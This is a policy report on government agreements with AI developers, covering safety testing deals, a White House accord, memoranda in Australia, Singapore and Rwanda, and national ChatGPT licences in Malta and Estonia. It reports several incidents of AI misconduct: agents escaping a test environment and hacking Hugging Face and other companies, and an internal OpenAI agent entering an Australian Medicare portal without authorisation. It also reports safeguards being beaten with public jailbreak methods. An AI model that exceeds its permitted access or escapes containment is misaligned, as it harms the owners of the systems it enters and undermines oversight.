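The Commerce Department announced the 2024 agreements without publishing their texts, so outsiders can't tell whether a company may veto a report. The testers' publications suggest that they had some freedom in what they reported. The American and British institutes released a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and another on OpenAI's o1 in December. In the first, American testers reported that publicly known methods had got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The finding was unflattering to Anthropic, although similar methods worked on other companies' models at the time. The report also came four weeks after the model's release, too late to help its first users decide whether to adopt it.

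*Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over what outside reviewers may publish. The companies have a good reason to want some control, because a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. But a company that can remove those details might also be able to remove an embarrassing conclusion. CAISI can evaluate open-weight models and publish the results without the developer's consent, because anyone can download them. In September 2025 it published a long and critical evaluation of such models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

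CAISI is not a regulator and can't stop a release. The closest thing to a waiting period is in an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. It encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The period was 90 days in earlier drafts. Newsday reported that participation is voluntary.

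A company that takes part must finish its model about a month before selling it. This gives testers some time, and a power company could use the model during that month to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers get access to it. After the month, the company can release the model regardless of what the testers found.

The testing agreements are voluntary too, but the US government could encourage companies to sign. A day before news of the May agreements, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group with power to review new models before release. Engadget argues that most companies would rather sign than risk the treatment Anthropic got from the Pentagon after insisting on limits to military use. The three companies had probably started negotiating before the New York Times report, so the possibility of a working group can't be the whole explanation.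 Still, a home state can threaten to regulate a developer or exclude it from federal contracts, and few client states can do either with much effect.

So far the testing seems to follow the pattern of the Huawei inspections, which led to repairs of specific faults. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The quick fix is valuable, but it doesn't show that testers can change how a company trains its models.

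### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed a short AI safety accord at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The list does not include Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May. Trump posted the text on his social media site, so it is easier to obtain than the testing agreements.

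The accord followed several incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic also reported that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

The accord has four voluntary steps. The companies promise "robust internal controls" to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intended. They will give their oversight staff enough authority to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Each company will also have an independent external auditor assess whether its controls work, and a board committee will consider the auditor's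 reports.

The White House announced no penalties or means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people might watch over it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse, so such laws look distant.

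A company that breaks its promise might still face legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public. It has often done so over broken privacy promises, and could in principle act against a company that advertised its commitment to independent audits but never hired an auditor. However, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and Duball notes that he left out the FTC.

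CAISI's testers work for the government, while an auditor under the accord would work for the company and report to its board. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but directors and auditors who mislead investors face legal penalties. The accord copies the structure of a financial audit without those penalties. Accountancy firms have noticed the possible new business. By early November, EY had published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), a guide for company directors.

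A board committee could still do some good. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security for months before the Hugging Face incident. A committee that received an auditor's report directly might have heard those concerns even if managers had dismissed them, and it would have had a harder time claiming later that it didn't know.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord as a start. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Enforcement now depends largely on whether President Trump would criticise a signatory in public. OpenAI's president,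 Greg Brockman, signed for the company, and he and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation doesn't prove that OpenAI got easier terms, but it makes the accord less reassuring, because Trump is its only enforcer.

### Australia's memorandum with Anthropic

Anthropic announced a memorandum of understanding with Australia on 31 March 2026. The text published by the Australian Government (2026) is dated 1 April, probably because of the time difference, and was signed by the industry minister, Tim Ayres, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Australia has a safety institute, good sites for data centres and a public service that might buy Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but it can't regulate Anthropic's training or threaten it with the loss of the American government's business.

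The published text and the company's announcement promise different things. The table sets the memorandum's main clauses beside what Anthropic (2026) told the public.

| Subject | The memorandum | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute and similar bodies; possible research with universities | Sharing findings on what models can do and their risks; joint safety and security evaluations |
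| Economic data | Using Anthropic's Economic Index to study AI's effects, especially in natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and finance | Sharing the index's data with the government, including to track effects on workers |
| Energy and data centres | Anthropic will align its operations with the government's expectations for data centres; the two will forecast infrastructure needs | Anthropic is exploring investments in data centres and energy |
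| Research and business | Help for start-ups, small firms and training; access to Anthropic's infrastructure for local industry and researchers | A$3 million in credits for four research institutions |
| Public service | Exploring support for the public service's AI plan | No further detail |

Joint evaluations and the sharing of risk findings are the most useful promises for a safety institute, but they appear only in the announcement. The memorandum's phrase "technical exchanges" could cover them, but it could equally cover a few meetings a year. Anthropic says the arrangement mirrors those it has with the American, British and Japanese institutes, and it mentions early access to models when describing those. The Australian memorandum doesn't mention early access, specify who may publish test results, or require Anthropic to tell the government when something goes wrong.

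The Economic Index is Anthropic's regular study of what people use Claude for. It could help a government see which kinds of work are changing well before the changes appear in official statistics. But it leaves out people's use of rival products, and Anthropic chooses what to measure. If Australian miners mostly used ChatGPT, for example, the index would make mining look slower to adopt AI than it was.

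Anthropic is providing the A$3 million as credits for using Claude, so its cash cost is probably much lower. An equal split would give each institution A$750,000. Two of the projects aim to speed up genetic research, including the diagnosis of children with rare conditions, and could do a lot of good. They could also create dependence, as teacher training in Kazakhstan may. The Australian National University is building Claude into new computing courses, and researchers who automate their genetic analysis with it will have to pay for Claude or adapt their software once the credits run out.

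The firmest clause is about data centres and says that Anthropic "will align" its operations with expectations the government had already published. The memorandum also says that Anthropic is committed to upholding Australian law, which already binds the company. Like the British memoranda, it has no legal effect and offers no advantage in procurement. It also offers none in grants or regulatory decisions, which is sensible because the government may soon legislate on AI safety.

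### Singapore's two memoranda

Singapore received money from OpenAI and a promise of safety work from Anthropic. Its May 2026 memorandum with OpenAI centres on an Applied AI Lab, where OpenAI engineers will help local organisations use the company's models in public services, finance, healthcare and digital infrastructure. The release from MDDI, the digital ministry, also describes workshops for teachers and small businesses and a bootcamp for mid-career software engineers, but it doesn't mention safety testing.

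The lab will grow to more than 200 roles over the next few years, which may account for much of the S$300 million that OpenAI promised. If each role cost S$300,000 a year (a guess), 200 of them would cost S$60 million a year, or S$300 million over five years. Singapore would gain skilled jobs and expertise. OpenAI would gain a large team inside the country's banks, hospitals and agencies, helping them build systems around its products, which could lead to future sales.

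Anthropic signed its memorandum on 14 October, at the opening of its Singapore office, and announced no sum. Constantin describes planned technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, along with work on skills and responsible adoption. Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the region, said that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*).

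This is a modest result for a state with unusually close ties to the company. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, and more than 1,500 officers at the government's technology agency write software with Claude Code. The investment may give Singapore some informal influence. It also gives the state a reason to want Anthropic's models to sell well, a potential conflict of interest for a government that is supposed to test them.

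Singapore's access also depends on American rules. Constantin notes that US export controls do not restrict Singapore, and that OpenAI and Google have sold advanced AI to the Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Chinese technology companies. Anthropic refuses such sales and has urged Washington to adopt broader controls. If it did, Singapore might have to police these subsidiaries more strictly to keep its own access.

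A legal right to access doesn't guarantee access. The European Union's AI Office can demand documents and request access to frontier models, but it has struggled to get access, including to Anthropic's Mythos. A voluntary arrangement can be quicker because nobody has to argue about the law. But if a company refuses, the EU can penalise it, whereas Singapore would have to appeal to goodwill or find another supplier.

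### An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The timeline of the breach comes mostly from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
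|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability, and the agency tells Australia's signals intelligence agency |
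| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and national cybersecurity officials |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The government discloses the incident |

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then obtained public and non-public files from the Medicare portal. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. The company later acknowledged that its models had reached other Australian government sites. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a notice about a sixth site.

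OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the incident. The company apparently didn't know about it for up to 54 of those days, which points to poor monitoring, but it did know for at least the last 29. OpenAI has said it wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Waiting is hard to defend, because Services Australia could have secured the portal in August without knowing everything the agent had done. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, in September. Marles said Altman didn't mention the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

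The Australian government was slow as well. Its AI Safety Institute, the body best placed to understand a misbehaving model, learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. Services Australia waited twelve days before asking OpenAI for details, although the email had offered a briefing. The agency may have been right to check the claim first, since a public inbox for security tips also receives mistaken reports and hoaxes.

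None of this involved a memorandum. Australia had signed one with Anthropic in April, but it had no clause on reporting incidents. OpenAI (2025) described its own national programme, OpenAI for Australia, as an initiative with "local partners" on data centres, skills and start-ups. The programme probably hadn't given OpenAI a contact in Canberra for security problems, since the company wrote to an inbox for tips from the public.

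Testing agreements like the American ones probably wouldn't have caught the problem in time either, because they concentrate on models that are close to release or already released, and this agent was still in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation. The White House accord does cover such behaviour, since it includes a promise about unintended access to other systems, but the companies signed it three months after the incident.

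Prosecutors have limited grounds for a case under Australian law. The federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, but the prosecution must prove that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says that nobody directed the models to enter these sites in the way they did. Prosecutors could instead argue that the company is liable because its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, but that is difficult to prove. A court in California may consider a similar question sooner, in a class action over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs argue that a company cannot defend itself by saying that its agent acted on its own.

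There also appears to be no law that required OpenAI to report what had happened. Australia's data-breach rules apply to an organisation that loses control of personal information it holds, but OpenAI was the intruder, and it says its agent took no personal information.

No clear legal duty applied, so parliament did most to hold OpenAI to account. The company apologised in late September and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon apologised again and said, "We also should have handled our response better." Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, pointed out that Altman was absent. OpenAI promised changes, including reporting incidents immediately, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. Anthropic told the same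 hearing that it had reviewed its own records and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems.

The tabled documents answer most questions about who knew what and when. They also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. They don't show whether the company committed an offence, and the assurance about patient records is based on OpenAI's own review. The government has set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and it plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. A duty to report incidents within a few days would have mattered more in this case than any clause in the Anthropic memorandum.

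## National ChatGPT licences in Malta and Estonia

Malta and Estonia have given ordinary people, rather than civil servants, access to a commercial AI product. Malta offers a year's subscription to anyone who finishes a short online course. Estonia supplies its upper secondary schools through the AI Leap programme. Both are small EU states, and OpenAI is a main supplier to both.

### How a Maltese resident gets ChatGPT Plus

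Malta's finance minister, Clyde Caruana, announced the scheme in his budget speech in October 2025, before the government had a supplier. BusinessNow.mt reported that he mentioned ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as possibilities. According to the government's launch press release, *Malta first in the world* (2026), the deputy prime minister then held meetings in Silicon Valley. Maltese diplomats there put OpenAI in touch with the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), the agency that runs the scheme. The scheme opened on 16 May 2026.

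Participants log in to the course website with an eID, Malta's national electronic identity. The University of Malta wrote the course, which takes about two hours and is available in Maltese and English. Anyone aged 14 or over can take it, including Maltese citizens living abroad. Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)* lists three compulsory modules, on the fundamentals of AI, everyday life and learning. People who pass get a certificate, then an email that gives them a free year of either ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid consumer subscription, or Microsoft 365 Personal with its Copilot assistant.

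OpenAI (2026) announced the deal as a partnership to bring ChatGPT Plus to all citizens and didn't mention Microsoft. As a result, much of the press coverage treated Malta as having one supplier. The second product, Microsoft's Copilot, gives the government an alternative if OpenAI raises its price, but it would help less if OpenAI's models became unavailable, because Copilot has relied largely on those models.

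About 6,000 people signed up in the first 48 hours, according to GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?* The MDIA had trained older volunteers to guide people through the material in parish halls. By early July, 15,839 people had finished, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By 3 November, about 50,000 had applied and about 32,000 had finished. Completions averaged more than 2,000 a week for the first seven weeks and a little under 1,000 a week after that, though summer may explain some of the slowdown.

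The 32,000 are about one in 18 of Malta's residents. Many of them probably used a chatbot already, since GovInsider reports that 46.5% of the population used generative AI before the launch. Some may have already been paying for ChatGPT Plus, in which case the state took over the cost.

### The agreement that parliament could not see

On 14 October 2026 the opposition MP Darren Carabott asked the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, to lay a copy of the OpenAI agreement before parliament (question 3564). Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports that Schembri refused on 3 November because the document contained confidential and commercially sensitive information, but offered to let Carabott read it in confidence. Schembri gave no price, commercial conditions or list of what each side has to do.

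A confidential reading would let at least one of the government's opponents check that the agreement contains nothing outrageous. But if Carabott found a bad clause, he couldn't quote it in a debate, and voters would have to decide whether to believe his hints or the minister's assurances.

Carabott asked for the document under parliament's own procedures, but residents can also request it under Malta's Freedom of Information Act. The Act lets a public body withhold trade secrets and information that would lose its commercial value if disclosed, but the body must weigh this against the public interest in disclosure. It can also release a document with the sensitive parts deleted. Anyone it refuses can complain to the Information and Data Protection Commissioner, and either side can challenge the Commissioner's decision before a tribunal and then in court.

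The law would let the government withhold a unit price while publishing the clauses on personal data, duration and renewal. Getting those clauses published could take years. About 40 public bodies appealed when the commissioner sided with The Shift, a Maltese news site that had asked for details of their dealings with a media company.

The best argument for secrecy is that OpenAI may have given Malta a discount that it doesn't want to give everyone else, and might not have offered it if other governments could read the contract. That is a reason to hide the price, but not the data terms. Britain's Ministry of Justice disclosed even the price of its ChatGPT licences.

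The data terms matter because ChatGPT Plus is a consumer product. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, each user contracts directly with the company. OpenAI can train its models on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user turns this off. Malta may have negotiated better terms for its participants, and if so, the government has a good reason to publish them.

The direct contract between users and OpenAI also affects who is responsible for ChatGPT's mistakes. A Maltese pensioner who gets bad advice from ChatGPT about a benefit has a contract with OpenAI. The MDIA chose and paid for the product but has promised users little beyond twelve months of access.

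### What Malta might be paying

Quartz (2026) noted that neither side has revealed the cost. At the American retail price of $20 a month, a year's subscriptions would cost about $7.7 million for the 32,000 people who finished the course, or about $138 million for all 574,000 residents. Newspapers tended to quote something close to the larger figure, which assumes that every resident, including young children, passes the course. Both figures also assume that everybody picked ChatGPT and that OpenAI charged the full price, which it almost certainly didn't.

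The Government of Malta's *Digital Decade Strategic Roadmap 2023* (2026), which dates from the month before the launch, sets aside €5.15 million for the subscriptions in 2026 and 2027, and €325,000 for the course, about a sixteenth as much.

ChatGPT Plus normally costs €23 a month, or €276 a year, according to Heise's *Malta's residents can use OpenAI or Microsoft AI for free*. The €5.15 million would buy about 18,700 annual subscriptions at that price, a number the scheme had passed by November. Spread over 32,000 people, the same money comes to €161 each. So if everyone who finished took up a subscription and the government has stayed within its allocation, it is paying at least 40% below the retail price. The discount could be far larger, because the allocation also has to cover people who finish in 2027. It could be smaller if the government has added money without announcing it or if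 many people never activated their subscription.

It is unclear whether Malta pays for each subscription or a fixed sum for the whole country. If it pays for each subscription, costs rise with participation, and the government has a reason to stop advertising the scheme once money runs low. If it pays a fixed sum, each extra participant costs the state almost nothing.

The allocation also makes it harder to treat the deal as a gift that needs no tender, and it is far above the value at which EU law normally requires competition for a public contract. According to the roadmap, the MDIA began "discussions to identify the company" in October 2025, and according to the launch press release, diplomats made introductions. Neither document mentions a tender. An exception in EU law may apply, or the agency may have bought the licences through an existing contract. Even then, the buyer normally has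 to publish an award notice, although it can leave out details that would harm a company's legitimate commercial interests.

### Who pays in the second year?

The first subscriptions expire in May 2027. Under its conditions, the MDIA "bears no obligation to renew, extend, or fund subsequent periods". Its chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, told GovInsider that the government hadn't decided whether to pay for another year but might do so if the first went well.

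The new money for AI in the 2027 budget is for businesses. On 29 October Schembri presented a €120 million scheme that gives companies a 60% tax credit on eligible investment in automation, AI and digitalisation. Illum's report on the presentation, *Il-Gvern irid jagħmel ix-xogħol li jiddependi fuq il-ħaddiema barranin aktar għali*, includes nothing about renewing the public's subscriptions. The roadmap's €5.15 million extends into 2027, but it may cover only the first year of a subscription for people who take the course then.

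Renewing ChatGPT Plus for 32,000 people at the retail price would cost €8.8 million a year, well over the whole two-year allocation. If the state doesn't pay, users can pay for it themselves or return to the free version. The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that OpenAI is testing whether people who would never have bought a subscription will keep one after a free year. If a quarter of the 32,000 did, they would pay about €2.2 million a year. That is trivial for OpenAI, but the company would learn from the result how much to offer a much larger country.

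### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia started with schools, where its education ministry announced the AI Leap programme in February 2025. The name refers to Tiger Leap, the 1990s programme that put computers into every Estonian school. A foundation set up by the state and private backers runs AI Leap. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* lists several entrepreneurs who helped, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

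The ministry said at the time that it had begun negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic, Euronews reported. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, which could have looked awkward if the company had won the pupils' contract. The foundation ultimately built the pupils' tool on OpenAI's technology and gave teachers ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

The fullest account of the first year of Estonia's pilot is *AI Leap*, a case study written with AI assistance and published on Apolitical, a network for public servants. The pilot covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and about 4,900 teachers. Teachers received accounts and training in August 2025, and they met in groups at their schools to compare what worked in class.

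Estonian pupils did not get access until late January 2026, because schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal lessons and because of rules on children's data. Lawmakers removed these obstacles by changing the law in December 2025, a step that national licences do not usually require. The delay meant that teachers had access several months before their pupils.

The pupils' application uses ChatGPT Edu but behaves differently from ordinary ChatGPT. A pupil who requests an essay on the Greek gods first gets questions about what the essay is for. The application answers in Estonian except in language lessons and keeps its replies short. Educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, such as prompting pupils to catch their own mistakes, and the team keeps testing and adjusting the application against them. The application can also detect warning signs in a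 conversation and direct the pupil to Estonian support services.

OpenAI is not allowed to train its models on Estonian pupils' conversations. AI Leap treated this as non-negotiable, but OpenAI probably found it easy to accept, because its business and education products already exclude customers' data from training by default. Malta's participants have the consumer version, which allows training on users' conversations by default.

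The pilot's budget was €4 million for the year, half from the ministry and half from private partners such as the telecoms company Telia. That is about €161 per pupil or teacher, the same as Malta's allocation per completed course, but Estonia's figure includes private money and also has to cover training and adapting the application. It is unclear how much of the €4 million goes to OpenAI.

### How much do pupils use it, and do they learn?

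OpenAI stated in May 2026 that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia, roughly the number of pupils offered it. By March, 7,700 had activated accounts, and just under half of those, or less than a fifth of the 20,000, used them in a given week. The education minister, Kristina Kallas, told Politico in May that about half of the pupils were using it.

Teachers adopted their tools faster. By March, 71% had activated an account, and 3,523 were active each week. But 71% of 4,900 teachers is only 3,479, fewer than the number active each week, so the foundation must be counting teachers in more than one way.

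Low use doesn't necessarily mean failure. AI Leap says it isn't trying to increase use for its own sake, and students near a deadline will always prefer an application that writes the essay to one that asks them questions. But between 64% and 90% of Estonian students already used commercial chatbots for schoolwork before the programme began, and the careful design does little good if most of them still use ordinary ChatGPT to write their essays.

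The University of Tartu is working with Stanford University and OpenAI on a large randomised controlled trial of the effect on pupils' learning. The researchers will combine chat logs with standardised tests and measures of motivation, persistence and self-regulation. According to the case study, which contains no learning results, findings are expected by the end of 2026.

Estonia gave the application to every school from the start, so the trial has no obvious comparison group. The researchers can still learn which design works better by comparing versions of the application, or pupils whose teachers use it differently. It will be much harder to tell whether pupils with the application learn more than pupils who use no AI, partly because there are so few such pupils in Estonia.

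Earlier experiments suggest that a chatbot's design matters a great deal. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* mentions trials in Turkey and the Netherlands where some pupils came to depend on a chatbot and did worse without it than classmates who had never had one. In a Turkish trial with nearly 1,000 secondary pupils, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of them a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT for maths practice. In a later exam without it, those pupils scored 17% lower than the control group, which had no chatbot. A second version, which withheld answers and gave hints written with teachers' help, largely avoided the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than the control group. Estonia's application resembles the second version, so the Turkish results give some reason to expect that it won't hurt pupils, but less reason to expect that it will help them.

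### OpenAI's Education for Countries

In January 2026 OpenAI launched Education for Countries, a branch of its national programme, with Estonia among the founding members. The other founding members are Greece, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Jordan, the United Arab Emirates, Trinidad and Tobago, and Italy's association of university rectors. OpenAI offers them locally adapted tools, teacher training and a research partnership that uses OpenAI's own measures of learning. Singapore joined in May, while its education ministry continued to explore other companies' tools.

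The early results mostly measure activity. OpenAI reports that more than a million students in Jordan have "engaged" with an AI assistant called Siraj, which could mean a single visit. In Slovakia, more than nine in ten of the university educators surveyed said they were more productive, and the average reported saving was around five hours a week. People often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and those who like the tool are more likely to answer the survey.

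OpenAI has committed to publishing the findings from Estonia, which is useful because the company supplies the product, helps run the trial and will present the results to other education ministries. The University of Tartu's involvement is a better safeguard, provided its researchers can publish a disappointing result without OpenAI's consent.

### Are these licences like free cloud credits?

Pierre-Carl Langlais, co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, compared Malta's deal to the way Amazon and Microsoft came to dominate cloud computing: "offering a ton of credits and then you're locked". Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription*, which quotes him, adds that Malta couldn't easily move its citizens to a competitor without dismantling the programme. Pleias trains its own models, so Langlais has an interest in the argument, but government cloud contracts give it some support.

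The comparison is weak for Malta because few participants will have built any software around ChatGPT. A Maltese graphic designer who has used ChatGPT for a year has old conversations, saved preferences and a habit of using it, but she could be working in Gemini within minutes. The state could switch even more easily, since the university owns no part of ChatGPT and the course could continue with another supplier. Participants already choose between two products in their email, and the MDIA could add a third. By the logic of lock-in, OpenAI can't charge the government much more than a rival would when switching is this easy.

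The training should also carry over to other chatbots. After the budget speech, Vanessa Camilleri, who lectures on AI at the University of Malta, argued in MaltaCEOs.mt's *Giving free ChatGPT to everyone will not build national capability* that education should not stop at "how to prompt". The course seems to go further. It concentrates on ethics and responsible use, and its advice on spotting an unreliable answer applies to any chatbot.

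Langlais's argument about habits is stronger. People rarely change a default that works, and most of those who don't want to pay next year will probably return to free ChatGPT rather than try another product. OpenAI would keep them as users and could show them advertising or sell to them later. The free year may therefore affect OpenAI's market share in Malta more than the country's budget.

Estonia would find it harder to leave. Its team has spent more than a year adapting ChatGPT Edu to Estonian schools, and its trial depends on that application. A new supplier's model would also have to be adapted and tested, and changing halfway through the trial could spoil the results. The number of users is also growing. The ministry planned to add 38,000 pupils in the autumn of 2026, mostly in vocational schools, and Eurydice, the EU's information network on education, confirmed in November that the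 expansion was under way.

But Estonia, unlike Malta, has also developed a test of what it wants from a supplier. The 19 criteria describe a tutor, and the foundation could use them to test how close Gemini or Claude comes. Teachers who already use Gemini could judge the results. Whether the foundation can move the rest of its work to another supplier depends on who owns the application and its instructions.

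### What it was worth to go first

Neither country offered OpenAI much revenue, but both could serve as examples to other governments, which OpenAI evidently wanted. In OpenAI's announcement of the Estonian deal, the company's vice president of education said the country was "setting an example for the world". Fifteen months later, OpenAI's George Osborne said of Malta's scheme, "Where Malta leads, I hope others will follow."

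Estonia seems to have used its bargaining position well. It was talking to two developers, had researchers who knew what they wanted, and could offer a whole country's schools as a place to study learning. It got a product that works differently from the one OpenAI sells to everyone else. According to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, the ministry and local university researchers were part of the team that tailored it. OpenAI also benefits because it can apply what it learns from this work in other countries, so Estonia didn't have to force the company to cooperate. The outcome is still better than the Caribbean telephone case would lead one to expect for a small state bargaining alone.

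Malta's result is harder to judge because the price is secret. The government got the standard consumer product, control of the course, and a rival product alongside OpenAI's. The obvious weakness in its bargaining position was that the finance minister had already promised voters a subscription and expected to launch it early in 2026, so when talks began, the government needed a deal more than OpenAI did. Naming Gemini in the same speech was a sensible way to reduce that weakness.

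If OpenAI gave Malta a large discount, it probably benefited most when it could announce a world first, which it can't do again for the renewal. Malta would therefore have been in the best position to settle a second-year price before 16 May 2026, but there is no sign in the MDIA's conditions or Brincat's remarks that it did. Malta can still invite Google and Microsoft to compete for 2027, and publishing the first-year price would give all three companies a figure to beat.

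## Agreements with Rwanda and Chile

Rwanda's and Chile's agreements are looser than the licences in Malta and Estonia. Under a three-year memorandum signed on 17 February 2026, Anthropic supplies Rwanda with software, training and credits, although the country is unlikely ever to be a large customer. Chile's memorandum with OpenAI, signed on 16 November, promises less but has caused more controversy. Rwanda previously relied on Babylon, a British health technology company, under a ten-year agreement signed in 2020, but the company collapsed in the fourth year.

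### What Anthropic supplies to Rwanda

Anthropic has agreed to help Rwanda's health ministry with its plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its efforts to reduce malaria and maternal deaths. Government software developers get Claude, the programming tool Claude Code, training, and credits that pay for their programs to use the model. The education part of the deal formalises a November 2025 agreement with ALX, an African training provider. Anthropic lists 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators, AI training for public servants, and a learning companion built on Claude for eight African countries. At the American retail price of $20 a month, the licences would cost $480,000 a year.

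Rwanda contributes mainly staff time and access to its institutions. Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, said in The New Times' *Rwanda-Anthropic AI deal targets health, education gains* that the company would develop applications "hand in hand with government teams". Anthropic gains experience with public health work in a low-income country and an example to show other African governments.

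What Rwanda keeps after its credits run out depends on how its developers use the tools. If a developer uses Claude Code to write a program that lists women due for cervical screening, the program will still run because it is ordinary code. If the program instead sends each patient's notes to Claude and asks whom to call first, it will stop working unless the ministry starts paying or switches to another model.

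The second program would also raise a data protection problem. The New Times reports that all uses must comply with Rwanda's data protection policies. A 2021 law requires organisations to store personal data in Rwanda unless the national cybersecurity authority lets them store it abroad. Claude probably runs on servers outside the country, so the ministry would need permission or have to remove identifying details first. The teachers' licences raise the same problem as Malta's, because Claude Pro is also a consumer product. Unless Rwanda negotiated different terms, a teacher who pastes in pupils' marks and hasn't opted out of training could be giving them to the company.

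In *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership*, Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation promised "strong country ownership", and its minister, Paula Ingabire, said the work would stay "grounded in our local context and priorities". But the ministry's and Anthropic's accounts only summarise the memorandum and describe plans rather than results.

Results will be hard to attribute to Anthropic. According to The New Times, the agreement has no fixed numerical targets, and Kelly said Rwanda's own development goals would be the measure of success. Rwanda has vaccinated girls against the virus that causes most cervical cancer since 2011, and it aims to meet the international elimination targets by 2027. If it succeeds, vaccinators and nurses will deserve most of the credit. Comparing screening rates at clinics with and without the new software would better show what Claude added.

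### Babylon's ten-year agreement

Babylon's subsidiary Babyl began work in Rwanda in 2016. Few Rwandans had smartphones, so patients called or texted from basic phones, and a clinician in Rwanda advised them remotely. According to INSEAD, the business school, Babyl later added AI to help sort patients by urgency in call centres and public health centres. The 2020 agreement offered free access to everyone over 12, as LaRock reported in *Telehealth unicorn Babylon signed a decade-long deal with the Rwandan government*.

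Babyl reported 2.8 million users by the end of 2022, about a fifth of the population, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy*. The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* gave a figure of 2.4 million. Both probably count registrations, which overstate how much people relied on the service. Babyl claimed 4,000 consultations a day, which would be about 1.5 million a year, or roughly one for every two registered users. That is still a lot for a country short of doctors. Babyl worked with 450 of Rwanda's 510 primary health facilities.

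In August 2023 a rescue deal for the parent company fell through and Babylon filed for bankruptcy in the United States. Telecare Aware reported that Babyl was winding down too, but Babyl's Shivon Byamukama told The EastAfrican that its clinicians were still seeing patients six days a week. In September Julien Mahoro Niyingabira, an official at the Rwanda Health Communication Centre, said the health ministry was in talks with Babyl about keeping services going, according to allAfrica. The service stopped that month, with six and a half years of the agreement left.

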